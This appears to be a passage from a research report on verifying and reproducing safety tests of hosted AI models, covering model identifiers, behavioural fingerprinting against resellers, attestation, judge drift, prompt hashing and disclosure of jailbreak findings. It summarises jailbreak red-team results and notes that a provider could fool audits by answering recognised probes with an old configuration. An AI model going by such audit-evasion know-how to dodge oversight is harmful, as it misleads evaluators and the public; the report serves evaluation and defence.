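The context can be a period, a region, a group of users or a combination of these. Opus 5 might be stable for ordinary customers over one afternoon, but it is not stable across all customers, because Anthropic offers some organisations in its Cyber Verification Program a version with fewer cyber restrictions.

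A claim is bound if its identifier refers to an actual system and keeps referring to the same one wherever and whenever people will use the claim. For example, "the model file with this hash, run with these settings, refused 98 of 100 requests" is bound, because anyone with the file can check that it is the same one. "GPT-4o does not flatter its users", written in early April 2025 and cited three weeks later, is unbound, because by then the name referred to a different configuration. Binding doesn't establish that a claim is true, because the test may have been bad, and an unbound claim may still be true of the system originally tested.

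The distinction matters most when an auditor tests a model before release. The auditor's certificate is meant to cover the system that the public later uses, but the name alone cannot show that this is the system the auditor tested. Replication is also harder, because a different result could be due to a change in the system.

Taken literally, the definition would leave almost no claim about a hosted model bound for longer than a few minutes, because a configuration includes the hardware and the serving software. Ristea and Mavroudis avoid this by calling a resolution unstable only when the configurations are "materially different", but they do not say who decides what is material. In a test of safeguards, a new filter threshold is clearly material, while a replaced graphics card usually is not.

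### OpenAI's label for its own configurations

Ristea and Mavroudis say that OpenAI offers the most detailed identifier of any provider. One of its interfaces returns a short string called system_fingerprint with every response. According to OpenAI's documentation, the string identifies the backend configuration that served the request. OpenAI advises developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system has changed.

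Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. For each measurement, they sent the same prompt 100 times from one American account, with a fixed random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero, so differences in their requests could not explain a change in the value. Four of the names include a date, which is supposed to fix the version.

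| Model | Date in the name | Share of the commonest value | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 13 May 2024 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o | 20 November 2024 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o | None | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o | 6 August 2024 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | None | 7.2% | 223 |

Even for the model name with the most consistent values, two requests picked at random would have returned different values at least 81% of the time. The study does not report this figure, but if the most common value covers 18.8% of requests, two random requests can match at most 18.8% of the time. Recording the value therefore does not give a tester a stable identifier, even with a dated model name.

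A new value may reflect only a different type of processor or a software patch, which need not affect what the system refuses, so the study does not show that OpenAI changed the model behind gpt-4.1, or its safeguards, 223 times. The overlaps between names suggest that the value also depends on the model. The undated name gpt-4o, which OpenAI says pointed to the August 2024 version, shared 121 values with that version, while the May and November versions shared none with any other name. A tester who sees a new value cannot tell which part of the configuration changed.

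An unchanged value would not prove that the safeguards were unchanged either, because OpenAI does not publish exactly what the field covers, and it may not cover the filters. Ristea and Mavroudis recorded only the labels and did not test whether refusals varied with them. Sending a set of borderline requests and sorting the refusals by value would show whether the variation matters for safety. There may not be much time to do this, because OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

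### Testing identity from outside

A tester without a reliable label can check whether a system's answers fit a behavioural fingerprint, which is a statistical profile of a model's earlier answers. Researchers developed most of these tests to catch dishonest resellers, who can profit by serving a cheaper model than the one the customer pays for. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only text and therefore works on closed models.

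The tester first chooses probes, which are questions that different models answer differently. Miao and colleagues ask the model to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and the options they pick most often differ from model to model.

Next, the tester collects a reference by asking the same questions many times at an endpoint they trust, normally the developer's own service. Miao and colleagues collect 1,000 answers to each of five probes. To check a suspect endpoint, they send each probe 50 times and compare the two sets of answers with a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts are from those expected if both sets came from the same source.

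In an invented example, the reference model picks red 700 times out of 1,000, blue 200 times and green 100 times. An unchanged model should pick red about 35 times in 50 tries, blue 10 times and green 5 times. If the suspect endpoint picks red 20 times, blue 20 times and green 10 times, the chi-squared statistic is about 19.9, and an unchanged model would produce a gap that large only about once in 20,000 tests. Counts of 33, 11 and 6 would not suggest a change.

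The tester also has to control false alarms. If each of five independent probes wrongly flags an unchanged model 5% of the time, at least one will flag it 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). Miao and colleagues therefore combine the five results into a single probability, using a formula that lets one very strong discrepancy count even if the other probes show nothing. They flag the endpoint if the combined probability is 5% or less. A daily audit would still produce about 18 false alarms a year on average for a system that never changed (365 × 0.05), so continuous monitoring needs a stricter threshold or a second test to confirm each alarm.

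When Miao and colleagues substituted each of 16 models for each of the others, the results clearly differed from those for unchanged endpoints. For the four models they examined most closely, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents, so an evaluator could easily afford to run it alongside every test of safeguards. However, a flag shows only that the answers differ. A different system prompt or temperature can also change the answers a model tends to give, and for some models even minor changes of this kind triggered a flag.

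### Catching a substitute model

In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed a fingerprint that such settings disturb much less. It uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models know common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary between attempts. For facts in between, a model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, and other models often give a different one.

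To build the fingerprint, Fang and colleagues have the claimed model propose numerical facts. They keep the questions about these facts that it answers consistently under different prompts and settings, then ask them again and count how often the model contradicts its stored answers. For Claude Opus 4.6, they kept 681 questions, and the model contradicted its stored answers on 4.3% of them. A suspect endpoint fails if it contradicts the stored answers significantly more often than the claimed model does.

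The test detected all 155 substitutions by a model in the same price tier or a cheaper one, and raised no false alarm in 16 checks of unchanged endpoints. Sixteen checks are few, and a false-alarm rate of up to about 17% could still produce no alarms. In 28 further checks with newer models there were also none, which lowers that limit to about 7%. (Neither limit is from the study.)

Fang and colleagues also checked 28 endpoints at six resellers and found 7 inconsistent with the advertised model. Six of the 7 were advertised as Claude. One endpoint advertised as Opus 4.6 contradicted the stored answers on 47.9% of the questions, which is hard to explain by settings alone, but two of the other flagged endpoints were close to the threshold. The researchers treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not proof of fraud. Even so, anyone who tests a model's safeguards through a reseller should first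 check that they have reached the right model.

A dishonest reseller might substitute a cheaper model for only some requests, which is harder to detect. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use their own copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Legitimate differences in settings tend to make all the answers more surprising or all of them less so, so the method corrects for this shared shift and then counts the answers that still stand out.

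When the substitute answered one in ten of 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was 6.9% or lower on each of 26 honest endpoints. It did badly when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one such setting, it caught the substitution in at most 7% of audits, even when the old release answered a quarter of the requests. Mei and colleagues tested only two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Outsiders cannot use the method on a closed model because they do not have the weights.

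Both tests are designed not to flag some changes that matter for safeguards. Fang and colleagues treat a different system prompt as harmless variation, and Mei and colleagues count a default system prompt among the honest configurations. That is sensible for catching resellers who cheat, since a reseller should not be accused of cheating because of a system prompt. But a system prompt can tell the model what to refuse, so an evaluator of safeguards needs to know when it changes.

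### Catching any change at all

Chauvin and colleagues built a test meant to detect even the slightest change to a model. At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick the most probable next token, so its first word is normally the same each time. But for some inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model alternates between them. A slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the two stops appearing. To find such inputs, the tester sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer.

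Three answers from an evenly tied input will match by chance a quarter of the time, so testing a single input would give many false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues use five inputs. If the ties are even and independent, all five inputs would each give three matching answers by chance only about once in a thousand checks (0.25⁵, a calculation not from the paper).

In laboratory tests, the method scored 0.90 on a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, at a cost equivalent to $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next-best text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost. The new method could often detect that someone had fine-tuned a model on a single example.

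Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The public changelog of the host Together AI confirmed one of them, showing that requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model now went to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The causes of the other seven are less certain.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on inexpensive endpoints, and it may not carry over to the strongest closed models. It requires access to the first word a model generates, and it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. Many closed providers also hide reasoning. Turning reasoning off would help, but *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) reports that users can't do this for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

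### A cheap signal that failed

Many providers' interfaces return the number of tokens in each prompt, for billing. Models split text into tokens in different ways, so these counts might seem to identify a model family with little effort. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested this idea by sending 30 texts to pairs of endpoints and checking whether their counts differed by a constant amount, as they would if one endpoint only added a hidden system prompt of fixed length.

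On the first 12 pairs, the method separated related from unrelated models perfectly. Chen then fixed the threshold and tried 12 new pairs. Only 6 gave usable data, because some providers limited or rejected requests or left out the counts. Four of those 6 pairs were related, and the method identified 2 of them. The sample is too small for a precise error rate, but it shows that perfect results on the pairs used to set a threshold can be misleading. Matching counts are good evidence that two endpoints process text in the same way, but they provide little evidence about the weights, and a dishonest provider could return false numbers.

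### What fingerprints miss

A reseller's customer can compare the resold model with the developer's own service. An evaluator checking whether the developer has changed its system has no independent copy to compare it with, only an earlier recording of the same service. The evaluator therefore has to record the system's fingerprint on the day of the safeguards test, because nobody can collect it afterwards.

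References may also go out of date quickly. When Tian compared answers from Claude Sonnet with references collected two to four days later, the test rejected 3 of 24 honest sessions, although it should reject only about 1 in 20. This is weak evidence of drift, since at least 3 rejections would happen by chance about 12% of the time (a figure not from the paper). But when Tian collected answers and references at the same time, the rejection rate was close to the expected level.

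Long conversations cause a larger error. When asked for a random digit at the start of a conversation, the open-weight model Gemma-3-27B gave 3 in 94% of cases, but after several turns it gave 7 in 77%. One set of random-number probes, which used fresh conversations as the reference, flagged the genuine Gemma every time. Tian's method sends the whole conversation so far to the official model four times at each turn and checks whether the suspect answer stands out from the official ones. Over four turns, this detected 81% of substitutions for two closed models and wrongly flagged 5.6% of genuine sessions. An audit costs about $0.45 for Sonnet. The method can help detect substitution by a reseller, but not by the developer, whose own service supplies the reference answers.

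A provider that recognises the probes can defeat most of these tests by using the old configuration to answer them and the new one for everything else. Many kinds of probe are easy to recognise. Tian trained a simple classifier that identified 98% of common probes while wrongly flagging 1% of real user requests. It recognised none of the knowledge questions in the style of Fang and colleagues before seeing an example, and 40% after seeing one. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest splitting the probes into a public set, which anyone can use to repeat the check, and a private set that changes over time. If only the private probes detect a change, the provider may have adapted to the public set.

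A more basic problem is that every test described so far may miss a change in the safeguards. Their questions, about colours or obscure facts, will probably never trigger a safety filter, so the answers will stay the same if the provider loosens only its biology filter. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026 with an added classifier, for example, a fingerprint of its ordinary answers could have matched the June version although the safeguards were different.

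An evaluator therefore also needs a fixed set of safeguard probes. These should include borderline requests, which the system blocks about half the time, because a system whose filters have weakened may still refuse nearly all plainly harmful ones. With 200 borderline requests, chance alone would rarely move the share blocked by more than about ten percentage points, so a fall from 50% to 35% would be good evidence of a change. However, the provider may train on the probes or put the account under stricter checks. Running them just before and just after the main test, along with the ordinary fingerprint, would at least show whether the system changed noticeably during the test.

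### Proof from the provider

Stronger evidence has to come from inside the provider's infrastructure. Attestation is cryptographic evidence from the serving hardware of which configuration produced an answer. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor designed so that even the machine's operator cannot secretly alter what runs there. The provider first commits to the weights and the serving configuration. The hardware then issues a report that ties a signing key to that configuration, and the system signs each answer with the key.

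A tester can check the signature without seeing the weights. If the provider later changes any part that the report covers, the report changes too. If a customer receives an answer with the same report as a published evaluation, the customer knows that the answer came from the configuration the evaluator tested. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that this works even against a provider who tunes a new configuration to imitate the old one, because the evidence does not depend on the content of the answers.

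The proof covers only what the provider puts inside the protected environment. If the model runs there but the filters and the router run elsewhere, a valid signature does not verify most of the safeguards. Frequent updates also cause problems, because a harmless software patch produces a new report just as a weakened filter does. Separate reports for the weights, the system prompt and the filters would let a tester see which had changed.

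Zero-knowledge proofs are a more flexible alternative. They let a provider prove a statement about a computation without revealing the data behind it. For example, a provider could prove that a model with a particular hash produced the answer, or that the settings stayed within declared limits. It could keep its weights and thresholds secret and still prove they are the ones an evaluator tested. Researchers are still working out how to apply such proofs to large models.

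Ristea and Mavroudis give no prices for either approach, but they name deployment cost as the main limitation of attestation. At commercial scale, attestation needs suitable hardware, a lot of engineering, and a signing-key management system that does not yet exist for AI.

Both approaches also need the provider's cooperation. An outsider cannot add a signature to someone else's service, and attestation assumes the provider set up the protected environment honestly. A provider that controls the whole process could still deceive a tester. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore recommend attestation mainly for regulation, where providers have a reason to cooperate, and behavioural fingerprints for researchers, who can use them without asking the provider.

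## Can another team reproduce the result?

Suppose a team reports that a hosted model gave harmful answers to 10 of 200 requests in March, and another team wants to check the result. The second team can recompute the score from the saved answers, send the same 200 requests again, or test the same conclusion with new requests and attacks. Which of these it can do depends on what the developer has done with the model since March.

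| Model since the first test | Rescore saved answers | Rerun the same test | Run a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Updated | Yes | Only on the new configuration | Only on the new configuration |
| Retired | Yes | No | Only on another model |

Rescoring needs only the answers and the scoring rules. It can reveal careless judging or an arithmetic mistake, but it can't show whether the system would have answered the same way on another day. Once a model is retired, rescoring is the only check left. Michaelov and colleagues mention a study that found large differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI no longer offers either version, so nobody can rerun the comparison.

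Running a new test takes the most work, but it provides the best evidence if its result agrees with the first, because two different tests are unlikely to share the same flaws. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) tested five hosted systems with 480 requests about biomedical misuse, including two systems that FAR.AI attacked the same summer. GPT-5.6 Sol gave detailed technical help with 21.5% of the requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 36.7%. Google's model again did worse than OpenAI's, even though the requests, attacks and scoring all differed from FAR.AI's. Because of those differences, the two tests cannot establish the size of the gap between the models.

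### Why a failed rerun is ambiguous

Suppose the second team sends the same 200 requests in September and gets 30 harmful answers. If the requests are independent, chance alone would produce such a jump only about once in a thousand tries. The first team may have been wrong, the two teams may have worked differently, or the provider may have changed the system. Ristea and Mavroudis note that a stable identifier would rule out a change to the system, but a hosted model's name is not a stable identifier.

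When researchers responsibly report a jailbreak, the developer may fix it, so reruns become more likely to fail. A failed rerun doesn't refute the original finding, because a saved harmful answer still shows what the system once did. A claim that the system refuses nearly all harmful requests has no comparable evidence, so it needs a new test after every important change.

### Identical requests, different answers

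Even an unchanged system often answers the same request differently, and setting the temperature to zero does not fully prevent this. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the grouping slightly changes how numbers are rounded in the model's calculations. Sometimes that changes which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested whether seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each accessed through two services, give the same output when a prompt is repeated. The 70 prompts asked whether public documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement, so the study did not test safeguards. Suzuki sent each prompt five times a day on two days. All 14 combinations of model and service gave differing outputs for at least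 one prompt, and 12 changed at least one verdict. Eight combinations rejected a temperature of zero. Google's four accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignore it.

Consistency also depended on which service ran the model. On the first day, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave varying outputs for 31 prompts through Anthropic's service and for 2 through Amazon's. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts all day but changed one or two the next day, so repeating a test five times in an afternoon can make a system look more stable than it is.

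Refusals vary as well. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. The verdict (refusal, partial help or full help) changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. At a temperature of zero, it still changed for 5% to 12%, partly because the judge was inconsistent. Copyright requests were the least stable, so weapons requests probably vary less. Large hosted systems with separate filters may behave differently.

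Overall scores vary less between reruns than individual verdicts do because many of the changes cancel out. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), between 1.0% and 4.3% of verdicts flipped when researchers reran a refusal test, but the main measure, which runs from 0 to 1, moved by 0.01 to 0.06. The paper reports that range as the limit of the differences the test can detect, so a smaller difference does not mean that a rerun failed to reproduce the result.

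Teams also have to make the same number of attempts at each request. If a system gives a harmful answer on 2% of attempts at every request, a test that tries each request once will give a success rate of about 2%. If the test instead tries each request ten times and counts any success, the rate will be 18%, and with a hundred tries it will be 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The scoring method can matter as much. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) collected 100 answers to each of 50 undisguised requests, and three scoring methods put the success rate at 100%, 80% and 50%. The highest figure came from a method that counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, even if the answer was incoherent.

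If another team writes new requests, its score can also differ by chance because of the requests it chose. The 480 requests in BioDisclose are variations on 24 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 9.2%, and the paper's 95% interval, which accounts for this grouping, runs from 3.1% to 16.7%. Treating all 480 requests as independent would give roughly 6.6% to 11.8% (a calculation not in the paper). If another team wrote new scenarios and got a score of 14%, that would look like a failed reproduction under the narrower interval, but it would be within the range the paper reports.

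### When the judge changes

Many teams use a hosted model as the judge, and its provider can update or retire it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges on the same machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen gave scores about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the old one. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written reasons still fitted each proposal. Its average score also rose, so a team that checked only the average would have thought the judge was more lenient and missed that it had mostly stopped distinguishing good proposals from bad ones.

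If the new judge is uniformly stricter or more lenient than the old one, the team can convert the old scores with a correction. If it ranks answers differently, the team has to rescore all of them. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the team shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls on a fixed sample are enough to distinguish these cases. Even a small uniform shift in scoring could have altered FAR.AI's results, because its judge applied fixed cutoffs.

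*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses such a sample to tell whether the judge or the system has changed. People label a fixed set of answers once, and the current judge rescores them regularly. Because the answers stay the same, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. The method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs when Li replaced one Gemini judge with a newer version, and in 110 of 120 runs after a switch to stricter scoring instructions. These judges scored general answer quality, so a team testing safeguards would need its own sample of harmful and harmless answers. With the human labels, the team could also tell which version of the judge was more accurate, which it could not do from old scores alone.

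### Telling the explanations apart

A team can also use the fixed borderline requests that can reveal a change in safeguards as a control set, sending them on the day of the original test and again on the day of the rerun. The table applies this check and some others to the invented example in which harmful answers rise from 10 in March to 30 in September.

| Check | Telling result | Likely explanation |
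|---|---|---|
| People reread the March answers | 28 are harmful | The first claim was wrong |
| The September judge rescores the March answers | It flags 28 instead of 10, though people still find 10 | The judge changed |
| Both teams' code runs on one open-weight model | The scores differ | The methods differ |
| The first team's code sends the control set again | More harmful answers by the same judge | The system changed |
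| The second team repeats its test over several days | Counts range from 9 to 31 | Chance |

For another team to reproduce the result, the open-weight model has to run under fixed conditions. Suzuki served Gemma 4 with software that makes each answer independent of how the server groups requests, and all 700 outputs over two days were identical. With that feature off and eight senders making requests at once, the output varied for 58 of 70 prompts.

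These checks can be inconclusive. A provider may have changed a filter on a subject missing from the control set, or trained on the control requests. Several explanations can be true at once. Most of the checks also depend on what the first team saved in March.

### Should testers publish their prompts?

Publishing a test's prompts lets anyone inspect and rerun the test. It also lets developers train on the prompts, and may give attackers prompts they can use. Keeping the prompts private protects the test, but readers then have to trust the testers.

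An ordinary test reveals even private held-out prompts to the provider the first time they are used. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this, which the team tried on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model and the prompts went into a secure enclave, the kind of protected hardware that attestation relies on. Each side could check a signed hash of the enclave's software before uploading anything, and code ran only if both approved it. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, encrypted the prompts, which came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and graded the outputs.

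The pilot still required some trust in Google. AVERI could not inspect all of the code because some of it remained proprietary, and Google's own service verified the enclave's report. As with attestation, a test of safeguards would need the filters inside the enclave too, and it could not reproduce account bans in that isolated setting.

An easier measure is to publish a hash of the prompts in advance. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives two properties of a cryptographic commitment: it reveals nothing about its contents, and its owner cannot later pass off different contents as the original. A team can add a long random string to its prompt file and publish the hash of the result before testing. Without the random string, an outsider could guess a short prompt and check the guess against the hash. An auditor who later receives the file and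 the string can recompute the hash. *TRUCE* (2024) proposes such a commitment to show that the prompts an auditor examined are the ones used in the test.

The hash does not show whether the prompts were good. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) calls results on a private benchmark "information-free in a vacuum". A dishonest team could also publish hashes of ten prompt sets and reveal only the set that gave the result it wanted, so teams should announce their testing plan along with the hash. *Hashmarks* (2023) hides the reference answers to sensitive questions instead of the questions, but concedes that this is an imperfect compromise. This method is better suited to testing what a model knows than what a system refuses.

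Teams can safely publish benign stand-in prompts, such as the mathematics questions from the research on the jailbreak tax. Another team can use them to check the code, settings and scoring from start to finish. But stand-ins cannot confirm the main result, because a mathematics question won't trigger a biology filter.

Only a trusted second team with the real prompts can reproduce the result without making the prompts public. It should rerun the test within days, before the provider changes much. This gives more people access to dangerous material and sends it to the provider again, and any flaw in the prompts will affect both results. For most teams, the best combination is probably to publish a hash beforehand and have a second team rerun the test quickly. The enclave is more ambitious, but it needs the developer's cooperation.

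### A proposed rule for conference papers

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible. It proposes that NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, set a standard for papers claiming that a frontier model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. Authors would list each claim, the evidence needed to check it, and its scope, including the model version, test environment and active safeguards.

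Each claim would then fall into one of three tiers. By default, authors would publish everything needed to rerun the test. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel would examine the material and publish a short statement on whether it supports the claim. If even the panel could not see the material, the claim could appear as context but could not justify a release. The conference would introduce a checklist in the first year, a panel for at most five papers in the second, and labels and penalties in the third, with penalties up to rejection without review.

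The tiers address the objection that some prompts are too dangerous to publish. Reviewers could also leak secrets or favour the labs, so the proposal includes fixed terms, recusals and access logs. Tests before release may not predict behaviour in use, but according to the proposal, the scope statement at least makes this uncertainty visible.

Vishwarupe and colleagues answer the objection that labs can simply publish elsewhere by saying that labs want the legitimacy of peer review. This is less convincing, because developers make many of their most important safety claims in system cards and company announcements, which no conference reviews. The rule is also a poor fit for outside tests of hosted models. An outsider could publish every prompt and the exact model name, and others could still be unable to rerun the test because the provider controls what the name refers to. The panel also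 would not have to rerun anything.

### How open does a model need to be?

Michaelov and colleagues ask which conclusions a closed model can support. It can provide existence proofs and solutions that others can verify. Measurements of a closed model's behaviour are reliable only if its version stays fixed. Comparing models also requires knowing which component caused the behaviour. Explaining behaviour from outputs takes information that providers often withhold, such as how likely the model was to give a different answer, and explaining it from internal workings requires access to them.

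By this standard, "Gemini 3.1 Pro has universal jailbreaks" is a sound finding, and saved answers can support it indefinitely. "Fable 5 resists attacks better than Grok 4.5" is a comparison, which is acceptable under the framework only in principle. It would help if providers let users choose an exact version, kept it available for a reasonable time and gave credible assurances of both. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that does this. They advise researchers to use open-weight models where possible, and say reviewers may reject papers that don't justify using closed ones.

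One objection is that the most capable models are closed. Michaelov and colleagues reply that claims of superior performance rest on the same unreliable comparisons. That reply doesn't address safeguard testing, where testers choose Claude or Gemini because people use them. The framework allows for this by recommending that research on possible harms look at deployed systems. Another objection is that open-weight models take money and expertise to run. Michaelov and colleagues reply that hosting has become cheaper.

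The framework's categories are also too strict for a test that controls for changes in the system. If a control set gives nearly the same results in March and September, the system could still have changed, but the March score is much more useful than it would be without that check. Open weights do not guarantee a repeatable result either, as Suzuki's trial with Gemma showed.

### The BioDisclose record

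BioDisclose is a good example of what to log. Zhu, Liu and Gu sent every request in a new conversation through the developer's official service and recorded these details.

| Item | What they recorded | Use to a later team |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The model's exact API name, and a code for each request's subject, scenario, framing and wording | Matching each answer to the right request and model |
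| Dates | A timestamp for each evaluation | Checking for known updates around that time |
| Settings | Temperature 0, at most 2,048 tokens per answer | Repeating the method |
| Response status | Answer, refusal by the model, or block by the provider | Counting blocks in the same way |

The response status matters because OpenAI's service blocked 93 of the 480 requests to GPT-5.6 Sol before the model answered. Counting those requests as safe gives the 21.5% that the paper reports, while leaving them out gives 26.6%. A second team that left them out could easily conclude that the safeguards had weakened, even if nothing had changed. BioDisclose scores answers with fixed rules instead of a hosted judge. The rules make mistakes, but anyone with the code and the answers can get the same scores years later.

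BioDisclose collected only one answer per request, so it cannot show how much the results vary between runs. Its exact model names and timestamps are kept in logs under the same access policy as the dangerous prompts, although timestamps would not help anyone make a weapon. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), a study of a much less serious subject, prints these details in a small table. The table lists the model name requested and the name returned, the server address, the three-minute period of the test and the settings sent, and marks the provider's undisclosed defaults as unknown.

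### What to archive

- Every request and full answer, including failed attempts, with sensitive text in secure storage
- The model name requested and the name returned, the provider, endpoint, region and type of account
- The time of each request in UTC
- All settings sent, any the provider rejected or ignored, and unknown defaults marked as unknown
- The response status, including blocks, errors, cut-off answers and switches to another model
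- The number of attempts per request and the rule for combining them
- The test code, the judge's exact version and instructions, and every score
- A sample of answers with human labels, for checking a later judge
- Control-set results from the same day, with repeated runs
- The published hash of the prompts, with the random string kept private

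## What should a report publish, and what should it withhold?

A good archive of a safeguard test contains material that nobody should post online, such as attacks that still work and the harmful answers they produced. The public report has to leave some of this out but still give readers enough to judge the result. Four kinds of information cause most of the difficulty.

| Information | Who publication could harm | Who may go wrong without it | How long it stays sensitive |
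|---|---|---|---|
| Working attacks | Victims of misuse | Developers with the same weakness, customers who think a system is secure | Until developers fix the weakness |
| Dangerous technical content in answers | Victims of misuse | Readers who want to know how severe a failure was | Indefinitely |
| The developer's trade secrets | The developer, and perhaps the public if rivals speed up | Readers who want to know what a conclusion rests on | Often months or a few years |
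| The evaluator's private tests | The evaluator, and anyone who relies on later results | Readers who want to know whether the requests were fair | Until the evaluator retires the test |

A jailbreak is useful only while it still works on some system, so delaying its publication is often enough protection. Instructions for making a nerve agent remain dangerous even after the model that wrote them is withdrawn, so an evaluator should never publish them. One transcript can contain both, in which case the evaluator has to edit it for both reasons.

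Trade secrets lose their value over time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company cannot share publicly. Seven weeks later, the company's chief science officer disclosed that most of the year's Claude models had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The reason for a redaction can therefore disappear, so a report could give a date on which the developer will reconsider each one.

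The developer has a fair claim to decide only about its trade secrets. It also has an interest in hiding embarrassing results, which it can describe as security risks or trade secrets. An evaluator who lets the developer decide about all four kinds of information cannot prevent this.

### Results without recipes

FAR.AI's July 2026 test of seven closed models shows how much an evaluator can publish about successful attacks without revealing how to carry them out. The public report gives counts, success rates, thresholds and general descriptions of the techniques. One chart shows how much individual techniques raised or lowered the success rate, but labels them with numbers instead of names. The report also includes two abridged transcripts, one from Gemini and one from Grok. Timm and colleagues shared the full versions privately with the affected providers.

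Before publication, the team also sent an unredacted report to frontier companies so the companies could correct factual errors and improve their safeguards. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can now request that version through a form that asks for their name, organisation and intended use. This is tiered release, in which different readers get different amounts of detail.

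Tiered release depends on who approves the requests. A rule that favours "established" researchers can exclude a capable newcomer, and each approval adds a possible leak. In a hypothetical case where 100 people receive a document and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Tiered release may be acceptable for attacks that developers will soon block, but it is a poor way to share weapon instructions, which most vetted readers don't need in order to check a success rate.

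Abridged transcripts make it hard for readers to judge severity. Google DeepMind's Rohin Shah objected to FAR.AI's result partly because jailbreaks differ in severity, and readers cannot tell from two shortened examples how severe FAR.AI's were. BioDisclose, the biomedical misuse benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, has a better solution. Its public descriptions replace restricted materials and quantities with placeholders, and it grades every answer on a four-level scale. An answer is "detailed" if it gives relevant technical specifics, and "executable" if it gives a coherent workflow with the main materials, steps and conditions.

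| Model | Detailed or executable | Executable |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 64.0% | 4.0% |

Gemini's result in the first column looks less alarming beside the second. It gave technical help with more than a third of the requests, but only about 5 of its 480 answers contained a whole procedure. Of the two weakest models, Qwen gave technical details more often, but DeepSeek gave complete workflows more often, in about 28 answers compared with 19. That difference could be due to chance, since all the requests come from only 24 scenarios.

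The grades come from fixed rules that check for features such as quantities and ordered steps. Zhu and colleagues did not determine whether the information was fully correct or would work in a laboratory. Still, the table contains nothing useful for making a weapon.

### Giving the developer time to fix a flaw

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the developer privately and publishes after an agreed time. Computer-security researchers often allow 90 days, as Google's Project Zero team does. This gives the developer time to fix the flaw before attackers read about it, but the developer cannot suppress the finding by doing nothing.

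FAR.AI gave much less notice. It published before the end of July, giving Google about a month at most and SpaceXAI less than three weeks.

A short disclosure deadline is easier to justify for a hosted model than for ordinary software, because the developer can change a filter on its own servers without waiting for customers to install an update. Within weeks, for example, Anthropic blocked the technique that led to Fable 5's suspension.

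Generally weak safeguards take much longer to fix. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards they tested came from more than a year of work on several layers of defence. Google and SpaceXAI could not have caught up before any reasonable publication deadline, and waiting a year would have left customers uninformed. The best approach is probably to publish overall success rates soon and withhold the details of each attack until the developer has had time to block it.

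Details of some attacks should be withheld for longer because the attacks work on several companies' models. The evaluator should notify every affected developer, and a publication deadline that gives the fastest developer enough time for a fix may be too short for the others. If the attack also works on an open-weight model, it may never be safe to publish, because nobody can update the copies that people have already downloaded.

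The report should give the date the developer received the findings, because the developer may block the reported attacks before publication. An evaluator who tests an announced fix should include new variants of the attack.

### What code names cost the reader

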